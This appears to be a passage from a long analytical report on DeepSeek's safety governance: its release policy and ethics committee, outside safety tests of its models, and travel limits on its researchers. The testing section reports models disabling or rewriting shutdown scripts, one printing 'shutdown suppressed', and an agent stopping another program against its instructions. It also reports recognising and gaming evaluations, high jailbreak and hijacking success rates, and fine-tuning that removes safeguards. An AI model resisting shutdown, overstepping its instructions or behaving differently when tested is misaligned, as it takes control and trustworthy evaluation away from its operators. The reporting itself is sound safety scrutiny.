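It works much less well for Model B. The closed model that scored 80 stayed on its developer's servers, so the strongest model that criminals could download still scored 40, and releasing Model B would add just as much risk in April as in March. Yet the closed model's improvement moved Model B out of the tier where DeepSeek has to keep the weights private unless it can show a margin, and into one where the committee may approve their release under the ordinary conditions. The main safeguard here is the red-line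 analysis, which DeepSeek must also carry out for L2 models. A hazard that was close to the line in March would still be close to it in April.

If several labs each release a model only slightly more capable than the last, each can truthfully report that it added almost no risk, yet the total after ten releases may be large. This is presumably why DeepSeek records a cumulative contribution as well as the marginal one. Recording both could prevent a series of small increases from obscuring a large total risk, provided that someone acts on the cumulative figure. According to ChinaTechNews, DeepSeek relies on expert judgement rather than numerical limits, so whether that figure ever stops a release will depend on the people making the decision.

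### The ethics committee

DeepSeek's AI science and technology ethics committee oversees and carries out the policy. It has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs. They come from management and from the teams responsible for safety, legal affairs, policy, models, products and operations. The committee can invite outside experts when it thinks it needs them.

On paper, this is a real change. In the lab that Liang described in 2024, nobody below him had a recognised power to stop a release. Now a committee must explicitly approve the release before DeepSeek publishes the weights of an L2 or L3 model, and if the committee does nothing, the weights stay unpublished. People who worry about a model therefore only have to persuade the committee to withhold approval, which ought to be easier than persuading the company to cancel a launch.

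How much easier depends on details the press accounts don't cover, such as who the members are, who appoints them and whether a majority is enough. The safety team is one of seven groups on the committee. If the committee is the minimum size, the safety team might have only one vote, while members from the model and product teams would vote on whether to release their own work. Liang could sit on the committee as part of management, or choose its chair. He could also overrule it, unless the full policy forbids that. Outside experts might balance the insiders, who decide whether to invite them.

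ChinaTechNews also reported that the teams that evaluate models must be organisationally independent of the teams that manage releases. If so, the engineers who test a model for hacking skill do not answer to the manager whose launch date depends on the result. This would be one of the more valuable provisions in the policy, since people seldom look hard for reasons to delay their own project, though both teams would presumably still answer to the same chief executive. The claim should be treated with some caution, because no other outlet reported it and ChinaTechNews is a trade site whose article puts DeepSeek's headquarters in Beijing instead of Hangzhou.

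The committee also has no vote on L1 models. Classifying a model as L1 means choosing the tests, the rival models to compare it with and how hard to push it to do its best. A half-hearted test of hacking skill would produce a low score, which would keep the model from going to the committee. If DeepSeek's evaluators are independent, their most important work may come before the committee meets.

The policy does not appear to give researchers a protected way to object when they think a colleague has chosen the wrong tier. Zhidx mentions a published contact channel through which DeepSeek accepts reports of problems after a release, and a promise to follow public reporting and research on its models. The channel may suit a university that has found a fault, but it is a poor route for an employee who wants to object before the launch and keep their job. None of the accounts describes a confidential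 channel for staff, protection against retaliation or a right to take a concern to the committee without going through a manager. The full policy could contain such rules, but they would do little to reassure a nervous employee if the company left them out of its public summary.

### What DeepSeek promises to publish

DeepSeek will issue a model card with every release of a general-purpose model, and a technical report where it considers one appropriate. It promises to include the model's name, version, release date, architecture and number of parameters, how much text it can take in at once, and its licence, intended uses and known limitations. Much of this has been standard in its documents for years. DeepSeek will also describe the data used in each stage of training and explain what it did with any personal information in that data. It has been secretive about data until now, so even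 a modest description might be an improvement.

Each card must now include a statement on risk. In it, DeepSeek has to confirm that it evaluated the model under the policy and name the areas it covered. It must also summarise the results, including those of any outside evaluation, and give its main conclusions and its reasons for going ahead. If DeepSeek does this properly, its documents will contain results on dangerous capabilities for the first time.

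"Summary" could mean anything from a page of scores to one reassuring sentence, so the first card DeepSeek publishes under the policy will be worth reading closely. A useful card would name the tests, report scores with the guardrails off and state the model's tier in each of the four areas. It would also name the models DeepSeek used for comparison, because outsiders could not check the tier without them.

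DeepSeek has tied these disclosures to releases. If the committee turned a model down, DeepSeek would publish no weights and quite possibly no card, and the public might never learn that the policy had worked. Outsiders might notice that DeepSeek was offering a model through its API without releasing the weights, but they could not be sure why. A private model also earns more, because customers cannot run it themselves and have to pay DeepSeek to use it. Liu doubted that companies would keep self-imposed promises once safety conflicted with commercial interests. But safety and commercial interests can also both favor withholding weights, and a company with new investors to satisfy could keep its best model private for the revenue and give safety as the reason.

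### Who can hold DeepSeek to it

At the moment, nobody outside DeepSeek can enforce the policy. It is not a law or a contract, and no regulator has taken on the job. China's proposed export rules would give officials a chance to stop a release, but the automatic licence for open-source models does not involve checking a safety margin. DeepSeek can change its tiers, its red lines or the membership of its committee whenever it likes.

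The most important judgements are the hardest for outsiders to see. DeepSeek's case for releasing an L3 model rests on a safety margin that it records internally, and ChinaTechNews noted that the company has not committed to publishing the full analysis. The outlet advised organisations subject to the European Union's AI Act that they may still have to test the weights themselves before any high-risk use. Zhidx, which was broadly favourable, called the text "only a starting point" and asked how DeepSeek would quantify the margin. Without a number, experts could disagree in good faith about whether the same tests showed any margin.

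A written policy still has some force without an enforcer. DeepSeek has now said publicly that it will test models with the guardrails off, require a committee to approve the riskier releases, and give reasons. Journalists, customers and the company's own staff can ask about each of these specific commitments, and the staff have a document to point to for the first time. If a model later did serious harm, an investigator could also ask to see the margin that DeepSeek had written down in its internal records, and the people who sign those records presumably know that.

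Outsiders can also check the tier DeepSeek assigned a model after its release, by testing the downloaded model against its rivals. If DeepSeek had rated a model L1 and it turned out to be better at hacking than any other open-weight model, a competent laboratory could show this within weeks. The discovery could embarrass DeepSeek and improve its next evaluation, but it could not undo the release.

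## What outside tests found in DeepSeek's models

Between September 2025 and November 2026, an American government centre, an American research group and two organisations in Beijing published safety tests of DeepSeek's models. The two Beijing groups found newer models safer than older ones, so the models have changed as well as the paperwork. But people who attack the models' safeguards still usually get past them, which is most serious for models whose weights anyone can download.

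### The American government's tests

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the American standards agency NIST, compared DeepSeek's R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1 with four American models: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, including private ones it had built with universities and other agencies. NIST published the results on 30 September 2025 in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

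R1-0528 was the most secure of the three DeepSeek models. With a common jailbreak, it still answered 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. CAISI also tested for hijacking, in which an attacker's instructions divert an AI agent from its user's task. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as those built on leading American models. In CAISI's simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away their users' login details.

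CAISI belongs to a rival government. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models, and Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented the results as "American vs. adversary AI". That rivalry may have influenced which tests CAISI chose. For example, it counted how often models repeated misleading Communist Party narratives, and found that DeepSeek's did so four times as often as the American ones. This finding is useful, but it doesn't show whether a model would help someone attack a hospital.

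The jailbreak result is harder to dismiss. A slanted choice of questions might move a score by several points, but it is unlikely to produce an 86-point gap. DeepSeek's own jailbreak results for R1, published in Nature two weeks earlier, were consistent with this. My one reservation is that CAISI's headline figure combines closed models with gpt-oss, whose weights OpenAI also releases, so it is less useful for judging open-weight labs.

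CAISI tested DeepSeek again in April 2026, when V4 Pro came out. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* covers capability and cost but has no jailbreak or hijacking results, so CAISI's work cannot show whether the 94 per cent has fallen. CAISI put V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier, while on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own report, it matched models that were two months old. CAISI estimated from a sample that V4 Pro would solve 32 per cent of 285 difficult hacking challenges. GPT-5.4 mini scored the same, Opus 4.6 scored 46 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 71 per cent.

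CAISI is part of a government that wants American AI to lead and might welcome such a gap, but it took sensible precautions. It chose its benchmarks before seeing any results, ran the weights on its own cloud servers, and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it had set the model up correctly. If V4 Pro is worse at hacking than DeepSeek's figures suggest, a failure of its safeguards is less dangerous.

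### FAR.AI's attacks on V4 Pro

FAR.AI, an American research group, tested those safeguards in May 2026 (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026, *Security Stress Test*). It sent V4 Pro requests about cyberattacks, terrorism, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons through DeepSeek's official API, as any customer could. V4 Pro refused every direct request. FAR.AI then tried three methods of attack, which succeeded between 98 and 100 per cent of the time in every area.

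None of the methods required expertise in machine learning, and the slowest took about two and a half hours of work. The model kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding while under attack, so the answers it gave were detailed.

Someone had already shared one of the three methods on social media for use against V3.2, the previous model, and it worked on V4 Pro without changes. Struppek and colleagues estimated that using it took about 15 minutes. Either nobody at DeepSeek tried it on V4 Pro before the launch, or somebody did and DeepSeek released the model anyway.

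FAR.AI gains attention when it breaks a well-known model, but it doesn't single out Chinese ones. Its *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026) estimates the cost of reliably jailbreaking each of four leading American models under identical conditions. The costs differed more than a hundredfold. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack, and FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for either below an estimated $14,000. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did much worse. The May test of V4 Pro included no comparison models, so it shows that the safeguards were weak but not how they compared with other labs'.

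### Fangcun AI's tests of an agent

Fangcun AI, a Beijing group whose core members come from Tsinghua University, studied how DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash-1017 behaves as an agent. It ran 34 evaluations of the model, which DeepSeek released on 17 October 2026. According to a Reuters story published by AsiaOne, *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026), the model did better than earlier V4 systems in several tests, including scenarios about blackmail and access to dangerous tools.

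Its response to being switched off depended heavily on the wording of its instructions. When it was warned that shutdown was imminent, it disabled the shutdown software in 39 per cent of tests. When the instructions explicitly told it to allow shutdown, the figure was 2 per cent. Fangcun's researchers concluded that "its drive to finish the job can still override caution". On that account, the model was removing an obstacle to its task, and an operator who knew to add a sentence to the instructions could largely prevent this.

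The model did not always follow instructions. In one long task, it stopped another agent's program to free up memory, although it had been told not to interfere with that program. Such lapses could affect many people. According to Fangcun, V4.1 Flash-1017 was the most-used model on OpenRouter, a platform that gives developers access to AI models, in the week after its release.

Fangcun took no money, free computing or special access from DeepSeek, and tested the model through the public API, but it does have ties to the industry. Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control*, reported that Tencent, which competes with DeepSeek and has invested in it, had worked with Fangcun and another safety firm to test its own Hy4 model before release. A group that wants more work of this kind has some reason to be tactful about Chinese labs, though the shutdown result was unflattering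 to DeepSeek.

### The assessment DeepSeek paid for

Concordia AI published the most thorough of these tests on 25 November 2026, eight days before DeepSeek posted its policy on systemic risk. DeepSeek commissioned the assessment. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) states that Concordia AI designed and ran the tests and interpreted the results, and that DeepSeek did not review, revise or veto the findings. The two agreed the fee in advance, and it did not depend on the outcome.

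These terms rule out the crudest kinds of influence, but a paid evaluator may still hope for another contract. Concordia AI also offers consulting, and DeepSeek's policy borrows red-line categories from a framework that Concordia AI helped write. Brian Tse, one of the report's five authors, has argued publicly that China takes AI safety seriously, and he might like to see a Chinese lab behave responsibly. But Concordia AI published several results that reflect badly on DeepSeek and included the worst of them in the report's summary.

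The assessment came too late to affect the release. The weights of V4 Pro 0813 appeared on Hugging Face on 13 August (NVIDIA, 2026), about 15 weeks before the report. Tencent's arrangement for Hy4 shows that a Chinese lab can have outsiders test a model before releasing it.

Le Monde Informatique's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) counted 36 evaluations in the 84-page report. Sixteen measured what the model can do, 13 what it tends to do, and seven how well it resists attack. They covered cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Concordia AI ran them through an API, with and without guardrails, and compared the model with V4 Pro 0424, the April version. It also tested the rival models GLM 5.3 from Z.AI (also known as Zhipu), Kimi K3 from Moonshot and GPT-5.6 Sol from OpenAI.

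The capability tests addressed the largest gap in DeepSeek's own publications. V4 Pro 0813 was less capable than the best closed models and the best open-weight models in all five areas. It could help a user find and exploit software vulnerabilities but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. Le Monde Informatique added that the model struggled with complex attacks that require many steps over a long period.

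Biology was the other main concern. The model beat human baselines on some benchmarks, and Concordia AI thought it might help users troubleshoot laboratory work or interpret DNA and protein sequences. Vaccine researchers need the same help, so such results are hard to interpret. They do not show that the model could help with every stage of making a biological weapon. In chemistry, the model knew a great deal but was not the strongest in the comparison.

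Concordia AI found that the August model's safety had "improved substantially" since the April version. The manipulation results were more mixed. The August model was much more likely than the April version to avoid persuading people on harmful topics, but still clearly less likely than the rival models. Its attempts at covert manipulation were also easier to spot, which makes it less dangerous but may mean only that it had become clumsier.

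Deliberate attacks undid much of the improvement. When Concordia AI used jailbreaks that adapted to the model's responses, the model's safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the area. Guardrails improved its resistance by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology. Concordia AI rated the model with guardrails at least as safe as comparable open-weight models, but the comparison is fair only if those models had guardrails too.

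### Shutdown scripts and awareness of being tested

The tests for loss of control produced the result that made headlines. As Faisal (2026) described in *DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script*, the model worked on a task in an environment containing a script that would switch it off once the task was done. Without guardrails, the model rewrote or disabled the script in 40 per cent of relevant cases. In one case, it changed the script to print "shutdown suppressed" and carried on working. With guardrails, the rate was 12 per cent.

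These figures are shares of test cases, not of everyday use, and Faisal noted that the public summary doesn't give the number of cases. The researchers also cautioned against reading the behaviour as intent. A model that has learned to complete tasks may treat a shutdown script as another fault to fix. But a failed off switch is a problem for an operator who needs to stop an agent, whatever the cause. Concordia AI also found that the model had only limited ability to copy itself, improve itself or act covertly for long.

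A more basic problem with tests like this is that the model may recognise them, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and may then behave differently from how it would in normal use. Clement Neo, whose Singapore lab Neo Research tested several Chinese models for evaluation awareness, told Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, that developers' own tests might then fail to reflect how a model acts after release.

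Neo Research placed models in fictional scenarios that threatened their goals or their continued operation, and checked whether the models recognised that they were being tested. Constantin (2026) reported in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* that Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 60 per cent. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored only 17 per cent, according to MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange that publishes news. The researchers attributed the lower score to weaker reasoning rather than better alignment. Chow reported that Chinese models' awareness of being tested had risen from almost none to nearly the American level within a few months.

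Concordia AI found much more test awareness in the August version of V4 Pro. Faisal reported that the model showed signs of knowing it was in a test in 80 per cent of the unguarded shutdown runs. It interfered with the script in 40 per cent. If both percentages refer to all of those runs, the model showed signs of awareness in at least half of the runs in which it interfered, so it did not interfere only in runs where it believed the situation was real.

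An operator would most like to know how often the model interferes when it believes the situation is real. Only 20 of the 100 runs bear on that, and the model might have interfered in all of them or in none. Awareness of being tested could lower the overall rate if it makes the model behave better, or raise it if the model decides that the scenario is fiction and nothing is at stake. Concordia AI treats the 40 per cent figure as an early warning, which seems right.

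If the August version recognises tests more often than the April version did, some of its better behaviour may come from that recognition. The same caution applies to Fangcun's comparison, because Fangcun warned that V4.1 Flash-1017 often appeared to recognise that it was being evaluated. Jailbreak results are much less affected, because usable instructions for an attack are just as useful to a criminal whether or not the model took the conversation for a test.

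### Why the percentages do not form a trend

The jailbreak figures for DeepSeek's models come from different tests and don't reliably show a steady decline in safety. R1 without its filter gave unsafe answers 85.9 per cent of the time in DeepSeek's own test, R1-0528 did so 94 per cent of the time in CAISI's, and V4 Pro did so at least 98 per cent of the time in FAR.AI's. But Ubicloud, a cloud computing company, gave V4 Pro 93.5 out of 100 for resisting jailbreaks on an established benchmark, which suggests that the problem is almost solved.

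The tests differ in their models, attacks, questions and rules for counting a success. A benchmark uses attacks that developers have had time to prepare for, while an expert team tries whatever works. One common grading prompt, reproduced in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), has an AI model score each answer on whether it refuses, how convincing it is and how specific it is, and choose the higher score when in doubt. DeepSeek's grader for *Nature* only sorted answers into categories, so the same vague answer could count as a success under one scheme and a failure under the other.

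| Tester | DeepSeek model | Comparison models | What the figure measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, September 2025 | R1-0528 | Four American models | Malicious requests answered, with a common jailbreak | 94% |
| FAR.AI, May 2026 | V4 Pro, April version | None | Successful attacks on dangerous topics | 98–100% |
| Ubicloud | V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8, Kimi K2.6, Nemotron 3 Ultra | Resistance to jailbreaks (higher is safer) | 93.5 out of 100 |
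| Fangcun AI, October 2026 | V4.1 Flash-1017 | Earlier V4 models | Shutdown software disabled after a warning | 39% |
| Concordia AI, November 2026 | V4 Pro 0813 | April version and three rivals | Shutdown scripts rewritten, without guardrails | 40% |
| Concordia AI, November 2026 | V4 Pro 0813 | April version and three rivals | Safety score lost under attack | 40–65 points |

The two shutdown figures, 39 and 40 per cent, are probably close by coincidence. Fangcun tested a Flash model, warned it about the shutdown and used the public API. Liu (2026) reported in *Early Testers Hail 'Incredibly Fast' DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in Beta Tests* that DeepSeek had adopted a new architecture for the model. If DeepSeek's guardrails were running on the API, the closer comparison for Fangcun's figure would be Concordia AI's 12 per cent.

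Models can be soundly compared only within one test, where they all face the same questions and grader. CAISI's gap between 94 and 8 per cent, Concordia AI's comparison of the April and August versions, and Ubicloud's results all meet this condition. In Ubicloud's test, V4 Pro scored 59 out of 100 for resisting planted instructions, the weakness behind CAISI's hijacking result, while the other three models scored above 99. Kimi K2.6 and Nemotron 3 Ultra are also open-weight models, so open release cannot explain the difference. Although part of the test used only ten scenarios, a gap of 40 points is large.

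### What improved, and who benefits

DeepSeek's newer models behave better than its older ones when nobody is attacking them. Concordia AI and Fangcun both found this, using different tests on different models, and only one of the two was working for DeepSeek. Part of the improvement may come from the models recognizing that they are being tested, but probably not all of it, since a model that refuses more dangerous requests in a test has at least learned which requests to refuse.

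There is no comparable evidence that the models have become hard to attack. The same public jailbreak worked on V3.2 and then on V4 Pro, so the closest thing to a repeated test shows no progress between those two models. That jailbreak may no longer work on the August version, but its score still fell by at least 40 points when Concordia AI attacked it.

Guardrails make up some of the difference, but only on DeepSeek's own service. Le Monde Informatique addressed its article to companies that run such models on their own computers. These companies have a reason to install filters, but a criminal who downloads the weights will leave them out.

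A criminal can also go further than these testers did by training a model to ignore its safeguards. *Illusory Safety* (2025), an earlier FAR.AI study, found that additional training could make a smaller model derived from R1 comply with harmful requests. The same was true of American models whose developers let customers train them. OpenAI can refuse a customer's training job, but DeepSeek cannot stop people from training models they have downloaded.

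Anyone who downloaded V4 Pro in April can keep using it without the August safety improvements. For now, the main limit on the harm is that an attacker could get more help from another lab's open-weight model, as Concordia AI found in its capability tests. That will stop being true if DeepSeek takes the lead among open-weight labs before its safeguards improve.

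## Whether DeepSeek's staff can leave, and whether they can object

Some of DeepSeek's researchers have needed permission to go abroad since early 2025. Their managers reportedly imposed the first limits, and by 2026 government agencies were reportedly imposing them too. Researchers can still leave for other Chinese companies. No current or former employee is known to have publicly objected to the release of a DeepSeek model. The travel limits may be one reason, but nobody is known to have objected before they began either.

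### Who restricted whom

Juro Osawa and Qianer Liu of The Information published the first report in March 2025. Three people familiar with DeepSeek told them that company executives had recently barred some of the staff who develop its models from traveling abroad freely. Two other people said Zhejiang officials were screening investors who wanted access to the company's leaders.

Many retellings confused the roles of the Chinese government and High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind DeepSeek. Asia Business Daily's *Confiscation of Employees' Passports, Ban on Overseas Travel* first said the government had taken the passports, then, a few sentences later, that High-Flyer had. The Decoder's *Chinese AI jewel Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns* was more careful. It left open whether managers or officials had ordered the restrictions, and noted that nobody knew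 how many of DeepSeek's roughly 130 employees they affected.

The managers may have been acting on official advice. At the start of that month, the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities were discouraging AI executives from visiting the United States and its allies. According to RNZ (2025), those who went had to report their plans beforehand and tell officials afterwards what they had done and whom they had met. The Decoder's *China's AI experts get quiet warning to skip US travel* adds that the guidance came from authorities in Shanghai, Beijing and Zhejiang, and was not a formal ban. Officials reportedly feared leaks, foreign acquisitions of Chinese technology and the detention of executives as diplomatic leverage. The last fear had a precedent in Canada's 2018 arrest of Huawei's finance chief at America's request.

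DeepSeek also had a commercial reason to keep its researchers at home. Liang said in his 2024 interview that the company's lasting advantage was its team and what the team had learned, not secret technology. DeepSeek releases its weights and describes its methods, so competitors have little left to take except what its staff know about the next model.

On 26 May 2026, Bloomberg reported that government agencies had begun to require approval for foreign trips by some AI specialists at private companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba. ThePrint's version of the story, *China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent* (2026), cites unnamed people who said the agencies chose founders, researchers and executives for their importance to the country, not just their seniority or employer. Some engineers previously had to report their trips but not necessarily wait for permission. Neither company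 responded to Bloomberg, and Reuters could not immediately verify the story (Ghosh, 2026, *China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek*).

The dates in later coverage conflict, mostly because writers conflated the 2025 and 2026 stories. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* dates the first limits at DeepSeek to "earlier this year", meaning 2026, a year too late. It also credits Bloomberg with reporting that researchers across the industry were surrendering passports to their employers, but the text in ThePrint mentions employers holding passports only at state-owned enterprises. InternetUA, relaying a later Bloomberg story, dates the government's curbs on private-sector staff to the beginning of 2026. That is compatible with The Information's report, which concerned a 2025 order by DeepSeek's own executives.

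A later Bloomberg story, from 28 September 2026, reported that the approval requirement now covered families. *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控 傳家人短期旅遊都須上報審批* (吳, 2026) says that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives needed permission even for a short holiday abroad, and that officials expected to add more names. Two of Bloomberg's sources said agencies had already told several specialists about the change. It is not clear whether any of those specialists work at DeepSeek.

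| First reported | Who imposed the limit | Whom it affected | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Local and national authorities, as advice | Leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers | Wall Street Journal, unnamed people |
| March 2025 | DeepSeek's executives | Some research and development staff | The Information, three unnamed people |
| May 2026 | Government agencies | Selected AI staff at private firms, including DeepSeek | Bloomberg, unnamed people |
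| July 2026, in force from September | The State Council, China's cabinet | Citizens who break technology export rules | Published regulation |
| September 2026 | Government agencies | Close relatives of some AI and chip executives | Bloomberg, unnamed people |

Who controls a researcher's travel affects what the researcher can safely say. If managers hold researchers' passports, someone who criticises a release must ask the people they criticised for permission to attend a conference. If a ministry decides who can travel, a sympathetic manager may be unable to help.

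### The exit rules of September 2026

Only one of these limits is published law, a regulation that took effect on 15 September. Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026) prints it in Chinese and English. Under Article 4, ministries may bar a citizen from leaving China if the person has broken export control or technology trade rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. The article restricts two other kinds of exit ban to between six months and three years, but sets no time limit for this one. Article 6 entitles people to written reasons and a way to appeal, but if telling the person might affect national security, officials can withhold both and need not disclose the ban.

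吳 presents the regulation as the legal basis for wider travel curbs. Song and Guan, lawyers writing for the firm Han Kun, read it more narrowly. They say Article 4 requires a violation, so ministries cannot use it against someone merely because of their job or employer. If they are right, the approval system Bloomberg described must have another basis, perhaps older powers or informal instructions, because it selects people for their importance and not for any offence. In March 2026, months before the regulation, officials questioned two founders of Manus about foreign investment rules and told them they could not leave the country, according to Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026).

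Nobody yet knows how ministries will apply Article 4. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist at the National University of Singapore, warned in The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) that officials can define security offences vaguely and adjust them easily. As of 6 November, TIMEWELL (2026) had found no implementing rules and no reported use of the power. The power could reach further if the export controls proposed in October take effect, because a researcher who took unpublished knowledge of large models to a foreign employer might then violate them.

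Under another part of Article 4, citizens who commit offences overseas that harm national security or interests can face an exit ban after returning home. The advocacy group Human Rights in China (HRIC, 2026) pointed out that no court takes part in the decision, and suggested that even an interview might count as such an offence. The suggestion about interviews is a worst-case reading, since the text requires unlawful or criminal activity. But revealing state secrets is a crime, and a DeepSeek employee has no reliable way to know whether officials would treat an unreleased model's hacking scores as a state secret.

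### The ways out that remain

In July 2025 a paper on processing long texts with less computation, by researchers from DeepSeek, Peking University and elsewhere, won a best paper award at the Association for Computational Linguistics meeting in Vienna. Its first author, Yuan Jingyang, presented it there. This shows that DeepSeek had not cut itself off from international science, but it is weaker evidence that its staff could travel, because Yuan was a doctoral student who had done the work as an intern.

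Moving to another Chinese company is easier. Luo Fuli, who had worked on DeepSeek's V2 model, announced in November 2025 that she had joined Xiaomi. DeepSeek's author lists for V3 and R1 are a partial record of departures, with an asterisk beside the name of everyone who has left the team. The lists do not include reasons, and pay, ambition or fatigue could account for all of these departures.

Blockchain.News' *DeepSeek Warns Investors* (2026) cites a June 2026 CNBC report that DeepSeek told its investors not to poach its staff. Tencent, an obvious place for an unhappy researcher to go, has since become one of DeepSeek's largest outside investors. If it accepted the same request, researchers would have one fewer large employer to choose from in China, although ByteDance and Alibaba would remain.

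Many of DeepSeek's researchers may never have planned to emigrate. *US chases AI talent abroad as China strengthens its homegrown pipeline* (Hsiao, 2026) summarises a Hoover Institution and Stanford study, which found that China now produces frontier researchers who have never trained, worked or published abroad. The travel limits matter less to researchers who don't plan to leave than to someone with a job offer in California.

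### Hirschman's argument

The economist Albert Hirschman set out the standard account of leaving and objecting in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). The managers of a failing organisation can learn that something is wrong when customers or members leave, which he called exit, or complain, which he called voice. Leaving is simple and needs no argument, but managers learn little from it about the cause. They learn more from complaints, but complaining takes effort and may achieve nothing.

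When people can easily leave an organization, fewer may stay and object to its failings. Hirschman's example was the Nigerian railway, which remained inefficient even though lorries competed with it. The customers who cared most about good service switched to lorries first, so the railway lost the people most likely to demand improvements. Losing them did not frighten the managers, because public money covered the losses. By the same reasoning, keeping worried researchers inside DeepSeek could make it safer, because they cannot easily leave and so have more reason to fix its problems.

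But Hirschman also thought that voice works best when the person speaking could leave. Managers listen to a complaint partly because they fear the person will leave if they ignore it. Someone who cannot leave may complain more often but achieve less.

An example with invented numbers shows how restrictions on leaving could weaken a researcher's objection to a launch. Suppose that a delay would cost DeepSeek 10 million yuan and losing the researcher would cost 30 million. If Liang thinks there is a 50% chance that the researcher will leave when ignored, ignoring them has an expected cost of 15 million yuan, so delaying is cheaper. If travel limits and no-poaching requests reduce that chance to 20%, the expected cost falls to 6 million and launching is cheaper, even though the model is just as dangerous. The calculation matters only if the researcher's evidence has not already persuaded Liang.

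Hirschman argued that loyalty makes people put off leaving an organisation and try harder to repair it. He also noticed that some harms still affect people after they leave. A parent who moves a child out of a bad state school still lives in a society with bad state schools. Likewise, a researcher who resigns over a dangerous open-weight release still lives in a world where anyone can download the model. That researcher has a reason to stay and keep arguing, or to resign publicly and explain why.

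Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and publicly criticised the company. He had refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he risked losing valuable shares. After the press reported on these agreements, OpenAI released former employees from them. Kokotajlo did not need a government's permission to leave, and journalists could report what he said.

### A researcher worried about a release

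Suppose a researcher at DeepSeek finds that a new model can guide a beginner through growing a dangerous pathogen, a month before the model's weights are due for release.

The easiest response is to object inside the company. In a lab as small as DeepSeek was in early 2025, the researcher could probably tell Liang directly, and since December 2026 an ethics committee has had to approve the riskiest releases. None of the reported travel limits forbids objecting, and they may encourage it by leaving the researcher fewer alternatives, as Hirschman's railway example suggests. But a manager can retaliate by refusing the next trip abroad without mentioning the objection, so a cautious employee might raise the matter once and then drop it.

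If that fails, the researcher could threaten to join a domestic rival. This threat has some force, because DeepSeek depends on a small number of skilled people and Chinese companies compete hard for them. But leaving may do little for safety. The new employer may be no more careful, and unless the researcher states the reason for leaving, DeepSeek may reasonably conclude that it was money.

Moving abroad would be a much stronger threat, since DeepSeek would lose knowledge to a foreign competitor and officials would want to know how it happened. The researcher would also be freer to speak from abroad. The reported limits restrict this option most, and the most important staff lose it first because agencies select people for their importance. Those are also the people whose warnings would matter most. ThePrint suggests that engineers with global ambitions may respond by leaving earlier in their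 careers. DeepSeek would lose them before they were senior enough to influence a release, and those who stayed would have fewer foreign contacts to consult about a worrying result.

Finally, the researcher could go public from inside China. They could be fired, face a claim that they had disclosed trade secrets and, if officials classified the test result, be prosecuted. If the researcher is an executive, officials might also block a relative's holiday. Going public is the only one of these options that would warn people outside DeepSeek in time to prepare for the release.

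The restrictions still let researchers object privately, but they weaken any threat researchers could use to back their objections, and they make it dangerous to warn the public. A founder who takes safety seriously might hear everything he needs to from private objections, but researchers would have little leverage over one who does not.

### What DeepSeek's people have said

In January 2025, the DeepSeek researcher Chen Deli posted happily on social media about R1's scores. After Liang met Xi the following month, nobody from the company spoke publicly for much of the year, according to Gizmodo's *I View the Impact It Could Have on Society Negatively*. Thorbecke (2025) wrote in *DeepSeek Is Warning of a Jobpocalypse* that the company skipped nearly all major technology conferences in that period. Liang had already declined an invitation to the Paris AI summit in February, though RNZ's account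 does not establish that anyone told him to.

Chen broke the silence on 7 November 2025 at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, Zhejiang. Chen appeared at the government-organised event with the heads of five other celebrated local companies, according to TechCentral's *DeepSeek warns of social upheaval from AI* (2025). Chen was enthusiastic about the technology but expected its effect on society to be negative. TMTPost's *DeepSeek Researcher Warns of AI's Long-Term Risks at World Internet Conference* reported Chen's prediction that AI would start to replace some jobs within five to ten years and could take over most human work within ten to twenty. Chen said technology companies would then have to act as "defenders". DIGITIMES's *As AI advances, DeepSeek calls for moral accountability* reported that DeepSeek also wanted companies to disclose which professions were likely to disappear.

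Chen's warning is evidence that DeepSeek's staff can speak critically about AI in public. Thorbecke thought it touched on a subject that Beijing had spent years trying to suppress, and Chen delivered it in front of officials. But Chen was talking about unemployment caused by AI in general, years from now. The published remarks do not mention biological weapons, cyberattacks or any fault in a DeepSeek model. DeepSeek had presumably chosen Chen to speak, so the appearance does not show what would happen to an employee who disagreed with the company.

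Liang has said even less about risk. His two long interviews, in 2023 and 2024, dealt with research, talent and chips, and both came before R1.

Information about safety staff is also scarce. Twenty people wrote safety questions for DeepSeek's first large chat model, but DeepSeek may have assembled them only for that task. The V3 author list divides people into research and engineering, data annotation, and business and compliance, with no separate safety group. By December 2026 DeepSeek had a safety team with a place on the ethics committee, but press coverage of the policy gives neither the team's size nor the name of its head. That makes it hard for outside scientists to contact the team and for anyone to notice if its members resign.

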